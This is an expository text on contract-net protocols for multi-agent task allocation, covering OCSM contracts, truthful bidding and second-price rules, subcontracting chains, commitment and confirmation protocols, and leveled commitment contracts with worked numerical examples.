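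Even agents that can use all four types of contract can get stuck, because the only improvement left may require a contract that combines types. For example, three centres might need to pass deliveries around in a circle, with one centre giving up two deliveries instead of one. Sandholm called a contract that can combine all four types an OCSM contract, after their initials. It is atomic, so either all its parts take effect or none do.

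His theoretical result is that agents that can make any OCSM contract will reach the allocation with the lowest total cost after a finite number of contracts, provided they keep trading for as long as a profitable contract exists. This holds even though every agent accepts only contracts that leave it better off.

Each contract lowers the total cost, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation. There are finitely many allocations, so the contracting must end. If the current allocation is not the cheapest, some OCSM contract leads directly from it to the cheapest. The agents who gain from that contract can use part of the saving to compensate those who would otherwise lose, so the agents have no reason to stop before they reach the cheapest allocation.

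The result gives no useful limit on how long the agents will take to reach the best allocation. Vidal observes that because OCSM contracts allow every possible step, the best allocation is always one step away, but the agents still need a way to find that step. Five centres can divide 20 deliveries among themselves in about 95 trillion ways. Large problems can require an impractical number of contracts, so the quality of the allocation the agents can reach in the time they have matters more.

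The result also assumes that the agents know their costs exactly and that the tasks stay the same while they trade. Neither was true of TRACONET, which estimated costs with a heuristic and allowed for new orders arriving during negotiation.

### Whether bidders should report their true costs

TRACONET's agents bid their estimated costs because they were programmed to. A company that could reprogram its agent would have reason to make it bid a different amount.

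When the price splits the gain equally, B can gain more by overstating its cost. B's cost for X is 30, and A has announced a maximum price of 40. If B bids its true cost, the price is 35 and B gains 5. If B is the only bidder, it can bid 39 instead, which raises the price to 39.50 and its gain to 9.50. A can respond by announcing a maximum below its true saving. But if A announces a maximum as low as 28, B has no reason to bid, and they miss a trade that would have saved 10.

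Sandholm thought that paying the winner its own bid would be closer to how competing companies would contract in practice. Under this pay-your-bid rule, an agent that bids its true cost makes no profit. B therefore has to bid above 30 to make a profit, but not so high that it loses to another bidder.

An alternative is the second-price rule, also known as a Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey. The lowest bidder still wins the task, but the manager pays it the amount of the second-lowest bid. Say that a third centre, C, bids 36 for X. B's gain then depends on its own bid as follows:

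| B's bid | B's gain if the manager pays the winning bid | B's gain if the manager pays the second-lowest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −5 | 6 |
| 30 (true cost) | 0 | 6 |
| 35 | 5 | 6 |
| 38 | 0, because C wins | 0, because C wins |

Under pay-your-bid, B does best by bidding just below 36, but it doesn't know what C will bid. If B bids 38 because it expects C to bid 39, but C bids less than 38, C gets the task and does it at a cost of 36, when B could have done it for 30. Under the second-price rule, B has nothing to gain by guessing C's bid, because its own bid decides whether it wins but not what it receives. Bidding above 30 risks losing a profitable task, and bidding below 30 risks winning at a loss, as would happen if B bid 25 and C bid 27.

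Vidal suggests marginal-cost bids on the grounds that competition should eventually bring prices down to marginal cost anyway. This is plausible when many bidders have similar costs, because a bidder that asks for much more than its own cost will then lose. It is less convincing for TRACONET, which had five centres and, in its simplest version, sent each announcement only to the centres whose main area included the destination.

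The second-price rule has weaknesses too. TRACONET's bidders can't see one another's bids, so a manager could claim that C had bid 31 and pay B only 31. Bidders could also collude. If B and C had the same owner, as three of the Finnish centres did, C could bid 39 instead of 36 so that B was paid 3 more.

The argument for honesty has a more basic problem when tasks interact. It assumes that B has a single true cost to report, but in the earlier example X costs B 30 without Y and 10 with it. Suppose the managers assign X first and the lowest rival bid is 20. If B bids 30, it loses X, and if it then wins Y it has missed a profit of 10. If B bids 10, it wins X and receives 20, but if it then loses Y it has to spend 30 and ends up 10 worse off. The right bid for X depends on whether B will win Y, which depends on how the other centres will bid, and they have to make the same kind of guess about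 B.

Agents don't have to guess if they can bid on combinations of tasks. B might offer to do X for 30, Y for 40, or both for 50, while C's costs are 20 for X, 45 for Y, and 65 for both. Giving both tasks to B is cheapest. To give B no reason to misstate its costs, the payment must again not depend on B's own bid. B should be paid what the tasks would have cost without it, which is 65, so it gains 15. When several bidders win, each receives the cost of the cheapest arrangement without it, minus the cost of the other winners' tasks in the chosen arrangement.

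These payments make honest bidding the best strategy only if the auctioneer finds the exact cheapest arrangement, which becomes very hard as the number of tasks grows. With twenty tasks, there are more than a million combinations on which an agent might bid. And if X and Y come from different managers, one party has to collect the bids for both and choose the winners, which brings back a central assigner.

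## What happens when a contractor subcontracts

Each contract has two parties. Davis and Smith expect that the contractor will typically split its task and award the pieces to other nodes, which may then subcontract in the same way. The rules for announcing, bidding and awarding are the same at every level.

### How the tree grows

The traffic network sets up its area, group and signal contracts before it starts tracking vehicles, but the contract tree keeps changing with the traffic. When a group of signals doesn't fit any known vehicle, the area contractor awards a vehicle contract. The vehicle contractor announces one task for identifying the vehicle and another for locating it, and issues more location contracts as the vehicle moves.

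The user decided the types of task and which type gives rise to which, but nobody drew up this tree in advance. The bidding determined how many nodes took part and what each one did. Davis and Smith point out that they describe the set-up without mentioning the number of nodes, their locations or the size of the region. They admit that a region needing several thousand area contractors might require another level between those contractors and the monitor.

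In the queens problem, even the number of tasks becomes known only as the work proceeds. With eight queens, the first processor awards eight tasks. A contractor whose queen is in a corner finds six safe squares in the next column, and the others find five, so the eight tasks lead to 42 more. If every board with one to seven queens becomes a separate contract, a search of all the possibilities takes 1,964 contracts, of which the first processor issues only eight.

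### What each node records

The appendices to Smith's protocol paper specify what a node stores about each contract it holds. Take the earlier example in which node A awards B the job of mapping traffic in a district, and B awards one half to C and the other to D. B's record of its contract with A has these slots:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| Name | A unique identifier for the contract |
| Manager | A |
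| Report recipients | The nodes to which B sends its reports, by default only A |
| Related contractors | Nodes with related contracts, such as those mapping other districts for A |
| Task | The type of task, its specification and the procedures for handling it |
| Results | The outcome of the work |
| Subcontract list | A record for each of the two halves |

Each record in the subcontract list gives the subcontract's name, its contractor, the task and the results. It also lists any predecessors, which are subcontracts that must finish first, and any successors, which must wait for this one. If B created a third subcontract to join the two half-maps, C's and D's subcontracts would be its predecessors, and B would not announce it until both were complete.

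### Waiting for a subcontractor

B's contract waits in the ready state until B's processor is free, then moves to the executing state when B begins work. B divides the district and keeps the two subcontracts in the announced state until it awards them. If B awarded one to itself, that subcontract would join B's ready contracts.

When B cannot continue its contract without a report from C or D, the contract moves to the suspended state and B works on another contract that is ready. If none is ready, B looks for new work by bidding or by sending a node available message.

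Suppose B takes on a ten-minute job for another node, and C's report arrives two minutes after B starts. The mapping contract returns to the ready state, but B doesn't interrupt the other job, so C's half of the map waits eight minutes. The mapping contract then takes priority over any contract that B has not yet started. B adds C's result to its records and, if D has not reported, suspends the contract again. Once B has both halves, it combines them, reports to A and moves the contract to the terminated state. B keeps recently completed contracts in that state for a while to help with recovery if a manager fails.

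This arrangement keeps B's processor busy, but A may get its map later than if B had waited. The same delay can occur at every level of a deeper tree.

### What travels up and down the tree

If A no longer needs the map, it sends one termination message to B, and B uses its subcontract list to stop C and D, so A needs no record of them. Managers lower down can also send termination messages to their contractors, and Smith notes in his paper on search that they can do so without waiting for reports to reach the top.

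By default, reports travel up one level at a time. C reports to B, and B uses C's results to write its own report to A. Each contractor passes on a more useful result and leaves out much of the detail. For example, the monitor in the traffic network receives area maps without the signals used to make them.

The records and the default route for reports determine what A can find out. A's record of the subcontract lists B as the contractor and has no slot for the nodes B has engaged, so A doesn't learn who holds the lower contracts. It also doesn't learn how many levels of subcontracting there are, because a report contains only the contract's name and a description of the result.

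A also doesn't see how B worded the subcontracts. Suppose A asks B for a map of all vehicles, but B asks C only for vehicles on main roads. C can do what B requested and report success, and B can send A a map that leaves out the side roads. A still has the task recorded as "all vehicles". The principal, for whom A is doing the whole job, knows no more than A unless someone tells it.

Likewise, C may not know whose job it is working on, because its record lists B as its manager and doesn't mention A.

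If B broadcasts its announcements, A can learn that B is looking for contractors, because every node listens to task announcements. But B addresses the award only to the winner, and nodes in Smith's system didn't examine other nodes' awards or reports. Smith suggested that doing so might be useful, though his aim was to help nodes make better bids and awards.

Two slots allow exceptions to the default route. If C's report recipients include A, C sends its result directly to A. The award message has no separate slot for naming report recipients, so B would presumably have to name A in the task specification. A would depend on B to do this, and on C to do the same if C subcontracted in turn. Sending every report to the top would also bring back some of the load that the tree is meant to spread. In the full queens search, the first processor would receive 1,964 reports instead of eight.

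The related contractors slot lets nodes communicate across the tree. If a vehicle crosses from C's half of the district into D's, C can contact D directly instead of going through B. In Davis and Smith's example, a node trying to identify a vehicle can likewise ask the sensor nodes for more data. Davis and Smith also allow one contractor to supply several managers. A node near the boundary between two areas might report its signal groups to the area contractors on both sides, so the contracts don't always form a strict tree.

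### How many messages a tree needs

If a root node awards three subcontracts and each leads to three more, there are 12 contracts in total. The table compares announcing these tasks to many nodes with awarding them directly. It assumes that managers have no broadcast channel and must send each announcement separately to 20 nodes, that ten nodes bid for every task, that each contractor sends only a final report, and that nodes chosen for directed awards accept them.

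| Messages | Announced task | Directed award |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | 20 | 0 |
| Bids | 10 | 0 |
| Award | 1 | 1 |
| Acceptance | 0 | 1 |
| Final report | 1 | 1 |
| Total for one contract | 32 | 3 |
| Total for 12 contracts | 384 | 36 |

With a broadcast channel, one announcement would reach all 20 nodes, and the total for announced tasks would fall to 13 × 12 = 156.

The root's three contracts account for 96 of the 384 messages. If each of the nine lowest contractors awarded three subcontracts, the total would rise to 1,248, but the root would still negotiate only three contracts. A contract net thus avoids the bottleneck of a central assigner, even though the network carries more traffic overall.

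A manager that sends a directed award gives up the chance to compare nodes. A refusal also adds two messages, for a total of 34 after the announcement that normally follows. Under these assumptions, trying a directed award first saves messages on average if nodes accept more than about one in 15 such awards. For a manager that can only guess which node is suitable, finding a better contractor is a stronger reason to announce a task than saving messages.

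### Dividing, calling and reselling

Dividing a problem and subcontracting the parts are separate steps. A single processor can divide the queens problem into boards and work through them all itself. A node that needs a Fourier transform but lacks the equipment can contract out the task without dividing it.

A subcontract also resembles a procedure call, in which one part of a program hands a job to another and gets back a result. Davis and Smith treat the ordinary procedure call as a degenerate case of their approach. The programmer names the procedure in the code, so the program doesn't choose one when it runs, and the procedure can't decline the job.

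They place several earlier AI systems between these extremes. PLANNER, a programming language, used a description of the goal to find suitable procedures, but it considered them one at a time and couldn't compare them. A later system, PUP6, could query several candidates, for example about their cost, before choosing one. In a contract net, nodes also choose which tasks to bid for. A directed award is closest to a procedure call, although the node that receives it may refuse.

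A contractor can also pass on its whole task. Davis and Smith's human experts do this when a task lies outside their field, and Davis and Smith planned to let overloaded nodes pass work to others. In TRACONET, the freight system, a centre could do this for profit. If A paid B 35 to make a delivery and B paid C 25 to make it, B would keep 10 without sending a truck.

B has no results to combine in this case, but it stays in the chain because A's record names B as the contractor and Smith's protocol has no message to replace B with C. C therefore reports to B, and B reports to A. Each resale adds a contract to the chain without making the task smaller.

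When contractors divide their tasks, subcontracting usually ends on its own. In the eight-queens problem, each level adds a queen, so there can be at most seven levels of contracts. There is no such limit when contractors pass on whole tasks, and a task may even return to the node that first announced it.

### When a task comes back to its first manager

Suppose A is busy and announces task T. B wins it but has won several other tasks at the same time, so it decides to subcontract T. C wins T from B and does the same. By then A has finished its other work, so it bids for T, and C awards it the contract.

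A now has a subcontract record for T with B as the contractor, and a contract record for T with C as the manager. The two contracts have different names, and neither record shows that B gave the task to C. Under CNET's default rules, A may even have an advantage in the bidding, since it probably has the procedures for a task it created.

If A carries out T when the task comes back to it, the circle does limited harm. A reports the result to C, C reports it to B, and B reports it back to A. At 32 messages per contract, the nodes have used 96 messages to return T to A.

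The outcome is worse if A passes T on again. Each trip round the circle adds three contracts, and nobody does the work. A node with a suspended contract can take on other tasks, so the nodes don't freeze. Each manager sees only that its contractor has not reported yet. Routine checks that the nodes are still running wouldn't reveal the problem. The expiration time wouldn't help either, since it limits how long nodes can bid, not how long a contractor can take.

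A termination message from A would travel round the circle and end each contract in turn. But A has no particular reason to send one, because it receives no information that the circle exists.

Some features of the protocol could sometimes prevent a circle. If A announced T because it lacked a sensor, and C's announcement still required that sensor, A would be ineligible to bid. This doesn't work if A announced T only because it was busy. A could also compare C's announcement with its own list of subcontracts, but it might not recognize the task, because an announcement describes the task only briefly and B or C may have changed the wording.

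Prices give better protection when agents bid their marginal costs. Suppose A saved 40 by giving up a delivery that C can make for 20. If A's other deliveries haven't changed, taking it back would cost A 40, so A wouldn't bid for it at C's maximum price of 20. If A has since acquired another delivery on the same road, it might make the first one for 15. The delivery would then return to A because A had become the cheapest centre for it. An error in A's route planning could also return the delivery to A, but without a real saving. Smith's nodes don't normally bid prices, so they lack this protection.

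A could have detected the circle from the contract names. Smith's signal contract is numbered 22-3-1 and lies three levels below the monitor, which would fit a scheme where each contractor names a subcontract by adding a number to the name of its own contract. If T were 22-1, B's subcontract would be 22-1-1 and C's would be 22-1-1-1. A could then see that 22-1-1-1 begins with 22-1, the name of its own task. But Smith requires only that names be unique and doesn't describe such a check.

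Managers could instead send a list of all earlier managers with each award, so that A would find itself on the list. But it would be too strict for a node to reject every task that lists it. In the queens problem, the first processor can usefully work on boards that descend from its own, because those boards have more queens on them. To tell this from a task going in a circle, a node would also have to check whether anyone had made progress on the task since the node last gave it away.

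## When a bid or an award becomes binding

A contractor that plans to subcontract promises its manager work that depends on other agents' promises to it. Its risk depends on when each promise becomes binding.

A **commitment** is one agent's obligation to another to carry out a task or honour an offer. A binding bid commits only the bidder, which must do the work on its stated terms if it wins. The manager can still choose someone else. An award commits both sides once the contractor has no right to refuse it. The contractor must then do the work, and the manager must provide whatever it offered in return. In Smith's protocol, the manager owes little because it pays nothing and can terminate the contract at any time.

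### Who commits first

Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Issues in Automated Negotiation and Electronic Commerce*, point out that one party always has to commit before it knows whether the other will. The party that answers takes no such risk, because its acceptance completes the contract. The designer of a protocol can choose the stage at which this happens, and so who has to wait:

| First binding step | Who waits | What can go wrong during the wait |
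|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The manager, which must accept any bid that meets its terms | The manager no longer gains by giving the task away |
| Bid | Every bidder, until it wins or loses | A bidder's costs change, or it turns down other work and then loses |
| Award | The manager, until the chosen bidder accepts | The bidder refuses, and by then the others have found work |
| Later confirmation | Whichever party confirms first | The same problems, for a shorter time and usually with fewer agents waiting |

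### Binding bids in the contract net and TRACONET

To save messages, Smith made ordinary bids binding. The obligation was mild because the protocol set no time for finishing, so a bidder promised only to do the task eventually. A directed award bound a node only once the node accepted it, even if the node had advertised itself as available.

In TRACONET, the freight system, a bid also fixed a price, so a bidder could lose money while it waited. Sandholm therefore had managers send explicit messages to the losers, which freed them from their bids and let them price new ones more accurately. He considered letting bids lapse after a time limit instead, but a manager would have had to make every award within that limit. He didn't know how to set a realistic one, because the time a manager needed to analyse bids varied with its workload.

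Binding bids also slowed the agents down, because each open bid lengthened the check that an agent's trucks could carry everything it might win. Some agents received announcements faster than they could process them. Sandholm solved this by having bidders ignore announcements older than a certain age, since bids on those would probably have arrived too late anyway.

Sandholm concludes that making the bids non-binding would have shifted the same problem to the manager. Suppose B wins a delivery from the manager, A, but may still decline it. A has to keep the delivery in its route plan until B answers. If A wins another delivery on the same road in the meantime, giving the first one away may no longer be profitable, but B may still accept it.

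His argument shows that some agent has to wait, but how many wait depends on when the commitment becomes binding. If bids are binding, every bidder holds capacity for a task that only one will get. If the winner instead confirms after the award, one manager waits for one bidder.

### A bid that depends on a subcontractor

Suppose agent A wants to bid for a job that manager M has announced. A can do half of it at a cost of 15, and agent S has offered to do the other half for 30. A bids 50, which leaves a profit of 5. Before M's award arrives, another agent hires S. The next cheapest subcontractor, U, charges 40, so the job would now cost A 55. A can deal with this risk in three ways.

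**A can bid early and risk S being taken.** If A wins, it gains 5 when S is still available and loses 5 when it has to hire U, so it profits on average if S is free more than half the time. If U is also taken, A defaults, and M is left without a contractor after turning the other bidders away.

If A reserves S before bidding, A's price is safe, but S has to turn down other work and sits idle if A loses. A self-interested S would want payment for this. If it charges 2 to hold its capacity and A wins one bid in four, A pays 2 per bid for an expected profit of 1.25. Reserving S is profitable only if A wins more than two bids in five. In a cooperative net there may be no fee, but the system still loses the work S could have done.

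**A can make its bid conditional on S**, offering to do the job for 50 if S is still free when the award arrives. A can't lose money, and S can take other work, but M now bears the risk of losing S. Suppose M also has a firm bid of 58, and would have to pay 70 if A's offer fell through after the firm bidder had found other work. A's offer is then better for M on average only if the chance of losing S is below 40 percent. M can't easily judge that chance, since it may know nothing about S except what A reports.

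The best choice depends on how often A wins, how much demand there is for S, and how easily M can find a replacement. Reserving suits a bidder that usually wins and needs a scarce subcontractor. Bidding early makes more sense when many subcontractors charge similar prices.

### The eager bidder problem

Any agent that bids for several tasks faces this difficulty, even without a subcontractor, because it has to decide when to reserve its own time, memory or trucks for them. If it reserves them too early, it may turn down other work and then lose the bid, but if it waits too long, it may promise more than it can do. In *The eager bidder problem*, Schillo, Fischer and Kray (2001) describe this dilemma and compare a simple solution, two more complex strategies and a statistical method. They find that none is best in every setting.

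The simple solution is for agents to reserve resources when they send a bid. Schillo, Fischer and Knabe (2001), in *The Contract-Net with Confirmation Protocol*, illustrate the drawback with 100 managers that each have one task and 100 agents that can each do one. Each agent can then make only one bid. If managers with several bids choose by lottery, an agent's chance of winning is about 0.64. Assuming that agents also pick managers at random gives roughly the same figure, because a given manager then receives no bid with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. More than a third of the tasks go unassigned, and as many agents are left idle. This is the result of a single round, and the losers could bid again if managers repeated their announcements, but that takes time.

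Statistical methods work like airline overbooking. Suppose an agent can do one task and wins each bid with a probability of one in five, independently of the others:

| Open bids | Wins nothing | Wins one task | Wins more than it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 38% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% | 26% |

With five bids instead of three, the agent is only slightly more likely to win exactly one task, but much more likely to win too many. It also has to know its chance of winning. Schillo and colleagues object that knowing this chance requires data gathered over a long period, and that the agent could still overbook. Another approach lets an overcommitted agent leave a contract for a penalty, but they say this requires more complex communication.

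### Asking the winner to confirm

The solution in the confirmation memo is to postpone commitment until after the manager has ranked the bids. It changes the FIPA version of the contract net as follows:

1. The manager sends its call for proposals, and agents reply without reserving anything.
2. The manager sorts the proposals and sends the best bidder a request to confirm.
3. The bidder agrees, which commits it, or refuses. If it refuses or misses a second deadline, the manager asks the next bidder.
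4. When a bidder agrees, the manager accepts its proposal and rejects the others, apart from those that have already refused.

If the best bidder agrees, this takes two more messages than the ordinary protocol. If all *n* bidders refuse, it adds *n* requests and *n* refusals, but the manager then has no rejections to send. In either case, at most one agent commits to the task.

The number of extra messages also depends on how much the managers compete for the same agents. In the example with 100 managers, suppose every agent bids for every task and all the managers rank the agents in the same order. The first manager to reach the top agent gets it, and the unluckiest manager receives 99 refusals before an agent agrees. All 100 tasks find a contractor, but this takes 5,050 requests and 5,050 replies, in addition to 20,000 calls and proposals. The refusals also cause delay, because each manager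 asks one agent at a time. The memo supports the protocol with counts of messages and commitments rather than experiments.

Confirmation also means that an agent risks almost nothing by bidding, since it can still refuse the award. A cooperative agent will bid only for tasks it could do, but a self-interested one can bid for everything and refuse all but the best offer. Managers could then spend much of their time offering tasks to agents that had little intention of accepting them.

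### Confirmation through a chain of contracts

Reserving resources at the time of the bid is especially wasteful when bidders subcontract. Suppose five agents bid for a job, each reserves two subcontractors, and each of those reserves two more. That makes 35 agents, including the bidders, but only seven will do the work. The other 28 keep their capacity reserved until the rejections reach them.

With confirmation, A can bid based on S's unconfirmed offer. When M asks A to confirm, A asks S, and A agrees only after S has agreed. M therefore has to wait for the request to reach the bottom of the chain and for the replies to come back.

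This works less well if S is no longer available. U would do its half for 40, so A could offer M the whole job for 56, less than the firm bid of 58, and still make a profit. But A can only agree to its original price or refuse, so M misses the cheaper offer.

Schillo and colleagues therefore let A answer a request to confirm with a second proposal. They designed this version for groups of agents that outsiders see as a single agent, with one member negotiating for the rest. A asks U to confirm and then sends M the new price of 56. M compares it with the other bids and may still reject it, in which case A passes the rejection on to U.

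The second proposal has to be binding, or the two sides might keep revising it indefinitely. A and U are therefore committed while M decides, which partly brings back the original problem. In the worst case, one agent at the bottom of every such group is committed, although only one group will get the job.

### Provisional awards and provisional bids

In *Cooperative Transportation Scheduling* (1996), Fischer, Müller and Pischel divide the award into two steps for a shipping company assigning orders to its own trucks. A truck without enough room for an order can bid for part of it. The company gives the best bidder a provisional award, announces what is left of the load, and repeats this until it has covered the whole order. It then knows what the order will cost and can quote the customer a price. When the customer decides, the company makes the awards definitive or cancels them.

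A truck with a provisional award changes its route plan but keeps a copy of the old one to restore if the company cancels. The company can thus base a firm offer on arrangements it has already made, but the trucks must hold space for an order that may never come. This matters less when the company owns the trucks, since it pays for the idle space but also gains from the orders it wins.

*An Extended Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocol* (Aknine, Pinson and Shakun, 2004) makes the first round of bids provisional as well. Agents answer an announcement with pre-bids. The manager provisionally accepts the best and provisionally rejects the others, whose bidders can then improve their offers. The agents then send definitive bids, which the manager definitively accepts or rejects. An agent negotiating over several tasks therefore gets a sign of which ones it is likely to win before it commits. In the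 example, A could wait for a provisional acceptance before reserving S, which would then sit idle less often. But each task needs an extra round of messages, and S could still take other work before A reserves it.

Commitment can come even later if there is a gap between the award and the start of the work. *DynCNET*, another extension of the contract net, lets agents reassign tasks during this gap as circumstances change. If a truck is still 20 kilometres from its load when another becomes free near the load, switching trucks wastes little driving. Subcontractors make this harder, because A may already have hired S by the time M switches to another contractor.

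### When a cooperative agent may drop a commitment

Even when agents commit late, circumstances can change before they finish the work. In *Commitments and Conventions*, Jennings (1993) describes a commitment as a pledge to undertake a course of action, and a convention as a rule for reviewing such pledges when circumstances change. He argues that every way of coordinating agents can ultimately be reduced to commitments and conventions.

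A typical convention lets an agent drop a commitment when it has achieved the goal, finds that the goal is impossible, or no longer has a reason to pursue it. A social convention also requires the agent to tell the other agents involved. Without that requirement, an agent could drop its part for a good reason while the others continued work that had become useless.

Suppose S has agreed to do half of A's job, and then S's equipment fails. S may drop the commitment, but it has to tell A. A then looks for a replacement, and tells M if it can't find one. If M no longer needs the job, M has to tell A, and A has to tell S. Smith's protocol has a termination message for this second case. In the first case, S can report failure, but the protocol sets no deadline for doing so, and if S waits a day, A could lose its chance to hire U.

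An agent that reviewed its commitments after every small change would get little done, while one that rarely reviewed them would waste effort on goals that had become pointless. How often a convention should require a review depends on how quickly circumstances change and how much the other agents rely on the result.

These conventions suit agents that share a goal. They don't permit S to leave just because another manager offers it 45 instead of 30, since A's half of the job is still possible and A still needs it. But a self-interested S would gain 15 by leaving, and the conventions alone give it no reason to stay.

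## Leaving a contract by paying a penalty

If subcontractor S's contract with A at 30 is fully binding, S has to turn down the other manager's offer of 45. If S can leave without paying anything, A can't rely on S. A penalty for leaving is a compromise. If the penalty is 10, S can take the new job, pay A the 10 and still be 5 better off, but it won't leave for an offer of 38.

A **leveled commitment contract** states the work, the price and a penalty for each party. Either party can leave by paying its penalty to the other, after which the contractor no longer has to do the work and the manager no longer has to pay the price. Sandholm and Lesser proposed the idea in 1995. They gave a first formal analysis in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996) and a fuller one in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001).

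The size of the penalties sets the level of commitment. A contract with zero penalties binds nobody, while one with penalties too high for any outside offer to offset is a full commitment contract, like the binding agreements in TRACONET. In Smith's contract net, managers could terminate contracts without penalty, which Sandholm and Lesser say worked because cooperative contractors did not need to be compensated for lost work.

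The agents know the penalty when they decide whether to leave a contract, which is not true of every withdrawal scheme. In the US Federal Communications Commission's auction of radio bandwidth, a bidder could retract its bid, but it had to pay the difference if the item then sold for less. This protected the seller, but the bidder had to decide whether to retract before it knew how much it would owe.

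### Why the contract does not list exceptions

The two parties could instead write a contingency contract, which makes their obligations depend on future events. For example, S might be free to leave if its equipment fails or if it receives an offer above 40. Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why this is often impractical for software agents:

- The company that owns an agent often doesn't know everything that might happen. Even if it does, programming all of it into the agent can be too laborious or too prone to error.
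- The value of a contract can depend on combinations of events, including the results of other negotiations. Twenty events that may or may not happen give more than a million combinations, and each might need its own terms.
- Some events are visible to only one party. If S alone can see whether its equipment works, it can claim a failure whenever it wants to leave.

Under a leveled commitment contract, S compares its options and pays the penalty if it decides to leave, without having to give a reason or prove anything. But the agents sometimes keep a contract they should have dropped. If they could foresee and verify every event, a contingency contract could in theory prescribe the best action in each case.

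Leveled commitment also saves computation. An agent that can withdraw from a contract can skip the capacity check that TRACONET agents made before each bid, and it can base its bid on a rough cost estimate. Only the winner then needs to calculate its costs carefully, and it can withdraw if the job turns out to be unprofitable.

### When it pays to leave

Suppose a manager and a contractor agree on a price *P* and on the penalties for leaving the contract, *a* for the manager and *b* for the contractor. The manager then learns the lowest price *v* at which another agent would do the job, and the contractor learns the highest price *w* that another manager would pay it. Neither sees the other's offer, but both know how likely each possible offer is. They decide at the same time whether to leave, and if both leave, both pay their penalties.

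A manager that ignored the contractor's decision would leave whenever *v* + *a* was less than *P*. With a price of 100 and a penalty of 10, it would leave for any outside price below 90. But the manager's cost also depends on what the contractor does:

| | Contractor stays | Contractor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manager stays | *P* | *v* − *b* |
| Manager leaves | *v* + *a* | *v* + *a* − *b* |

If the contractor leaves, the manager is free to take its outside offer anyway, so it would have wasted *a* by leaving too. Leaving helps only if the contractor stays, in which case it saves *P* − *v* before the penalty. Let *q* be the chance that the contractor leaves. The manager should leave if

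(1 − *q*) × (*P* − *v*) > *a*

which is the same as

*v* < *P* − *a* / (1 − *q*)

This matches the rule in the 2001 paper. The contractor's penalty *b* drops out because the manager receives it whether or not the manager itself leaves, although *b* affects how likely the contractor is to leave.

With *P* = 100, *a* = 10 and *q* = 0.5, the threshold is 80 instead of 90. Suppose the manager finds an outside price of 85. If it leaves, it pays 95. If it stays, it pays 100 or 85 with equal probability, or 92.50 on average. The penalty it expects to receive from the contractor reduces both amounts equally, so staying costs less.

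The contractor's rule has the same form. If *p* is the chance that the manager leaves, the contractor should leave if

*w* > *P* + *b* / (1 − *p*)

Each agent therefore has a reason to let the other leave first, since the one that stays avoids its own penalty and collects the other's, so they may keep a contract that neither wants. Suppose both penalties are 10 and each agent thinks the other has an even chance of leaving. The manager has found a price of 85 elsewhere, and the contractor has an outside offer of 115. The manager would leave only for a price below 80, and the contractor only for an offer above 120, so both stay. Yet if the manager had left, it would have paid 95, including the penalty, instead of 100, and the contractor would have received 125 instead of 100.

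The two thresholds depend on each other, so the agents need a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which each threshold is the best reply to the other. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) gives methods for calculating these thresholds and for choosing the price and penalties.

### Gains over a binding contract

Sandholm and Lesser show that the right to leave can make agents better off, even though they sometimes wait too long. In their example, the manager's outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the contractor's outside offer anything from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the manager expects to pay 50 and the contractor expects to earn 55. No binding contract is possible, because the manager won't pay more than 50 and the contractor won't accept less than 55.

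The manager and contractor can still agree on a leveled commitment contract with a price of 52.50, a manager's penalty of 26.25 and a contractor's penalty of 30. In equilibrium, the manager leaves if it finds a price below 20.50, and the contractor leaves if it gets an offer above 90.24. The manager's expected cost falls from 50 to about 44.94, and the contractor's expected income rises from 55 to about 59.81. The contract protects both agents against poor outside offers while letting them take very good ones.

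A range of penalties can benefit both agents. At the same price, if the manager's penalty is so high that the manager never leaves, any contractor's penalty between 2.50 and about 34 makes both agents better off than without a contract.

A leveled commitment contract can also improve on a binding contract that both agents would accept. Sandholm and Lesser prove that one exists with a higher expected payoff for both, provided that at least one of these conditions holds:

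- The manager's outside price may turn out lower than the contractor's average outside offer, and there is an upper limit to what the contractor could be offered.
- The contractor's outside offer may turn out higher than the manager's average outside price, and there is a lower limit to what the manager could be asked to pay.

The limits allow one party's penalty to be set so high that that party never leaves, and the proof relies on this. Suppose the binding price is 80 and the contractor could earn 70 elsewhere on average. The manager has a one in five chance of finding an outside price of 40, and otherwise the price is 120. The manager and contractor replace the binding contract with a leveled one at a price of 82, with a penalty of 12 for the manager and one too high for the contractor ever to leave.

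If the manager stays, the contractor receives 82. If the manager leaves, the contractor gets the penalty of 12 and earns an average of 70 elsewhere, which also totals 82, so it gains 2 either way. The manager pays 52 when it finds the low price and 82 when it doesn't, for an average of 76, so it gains 4. These gains come from the cases in which another agent can do the job for 40 while the contractor earns 70 on other work.

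These results assume that both agents care only about their average payoff, need only one contract each, and know how likely the various outside offers are. They also assume that the two agents' outside offers are independent. The theorem shows that a suitable contract exists, but badly chosen penalties could still leave one agent worse off.

### Who decides first

The rules can also require one agent to decide first, or cancel both penalties when both agents leave. The contractor's threshold depends on which rule applies. The examples below use a price of 100 and an even chance that the manager leaves. When the contractor decides first, *p* is the chance that the manager leaves after the contractor has decided to stay.

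| Rule | The contractor leaves if *w* is above | *a* = 10, *b* = 10 | *a* = 30, *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor decides first | *P* + (*b* + *p* × *a*) / (1 − *p*) | 130 | 150 |
| Both decide at once, and both pay if both leave | *P* + *b* / (1 − *p*) | 120 | 120 |
| Both decide at once, and neither pays if both leave | *P* + *b* + *p* × *a* / (1 − *p*) | 120 | 140 |

The contractor is most reluctant to leave when it has to decide first, because by leaving it gives up any chance of receiving the manager's penalty. If the contractor does leave, the manager has no reason to pay to leave too. Otherwise, the manager leaves whenever its outside price plus its penalty is less than the contract price.

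Sandholm and Lesser state that the contractor is more reluctant to leave when both pay than when neither does. Their formulas give this order only if the contractor's penalty is larger than the manager's, and the last column of the table shows the reverse. If the manager leaves, a contractor that also leaves must pay its own penalty under the both-pay rule, whereas under the neither-pays rule it gives up the penalty the manager would have paid it for staying.

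For any given contract, the choice of rule affects when agents leave. But Sandholm and Lesser report that all three rules produce the same total payoff if the designer chooses the best price and penalties separately for each rule. This result, known as surplus equivalence, holds for agents that care only about their average payoff, but not for those that dislike or seek risk.

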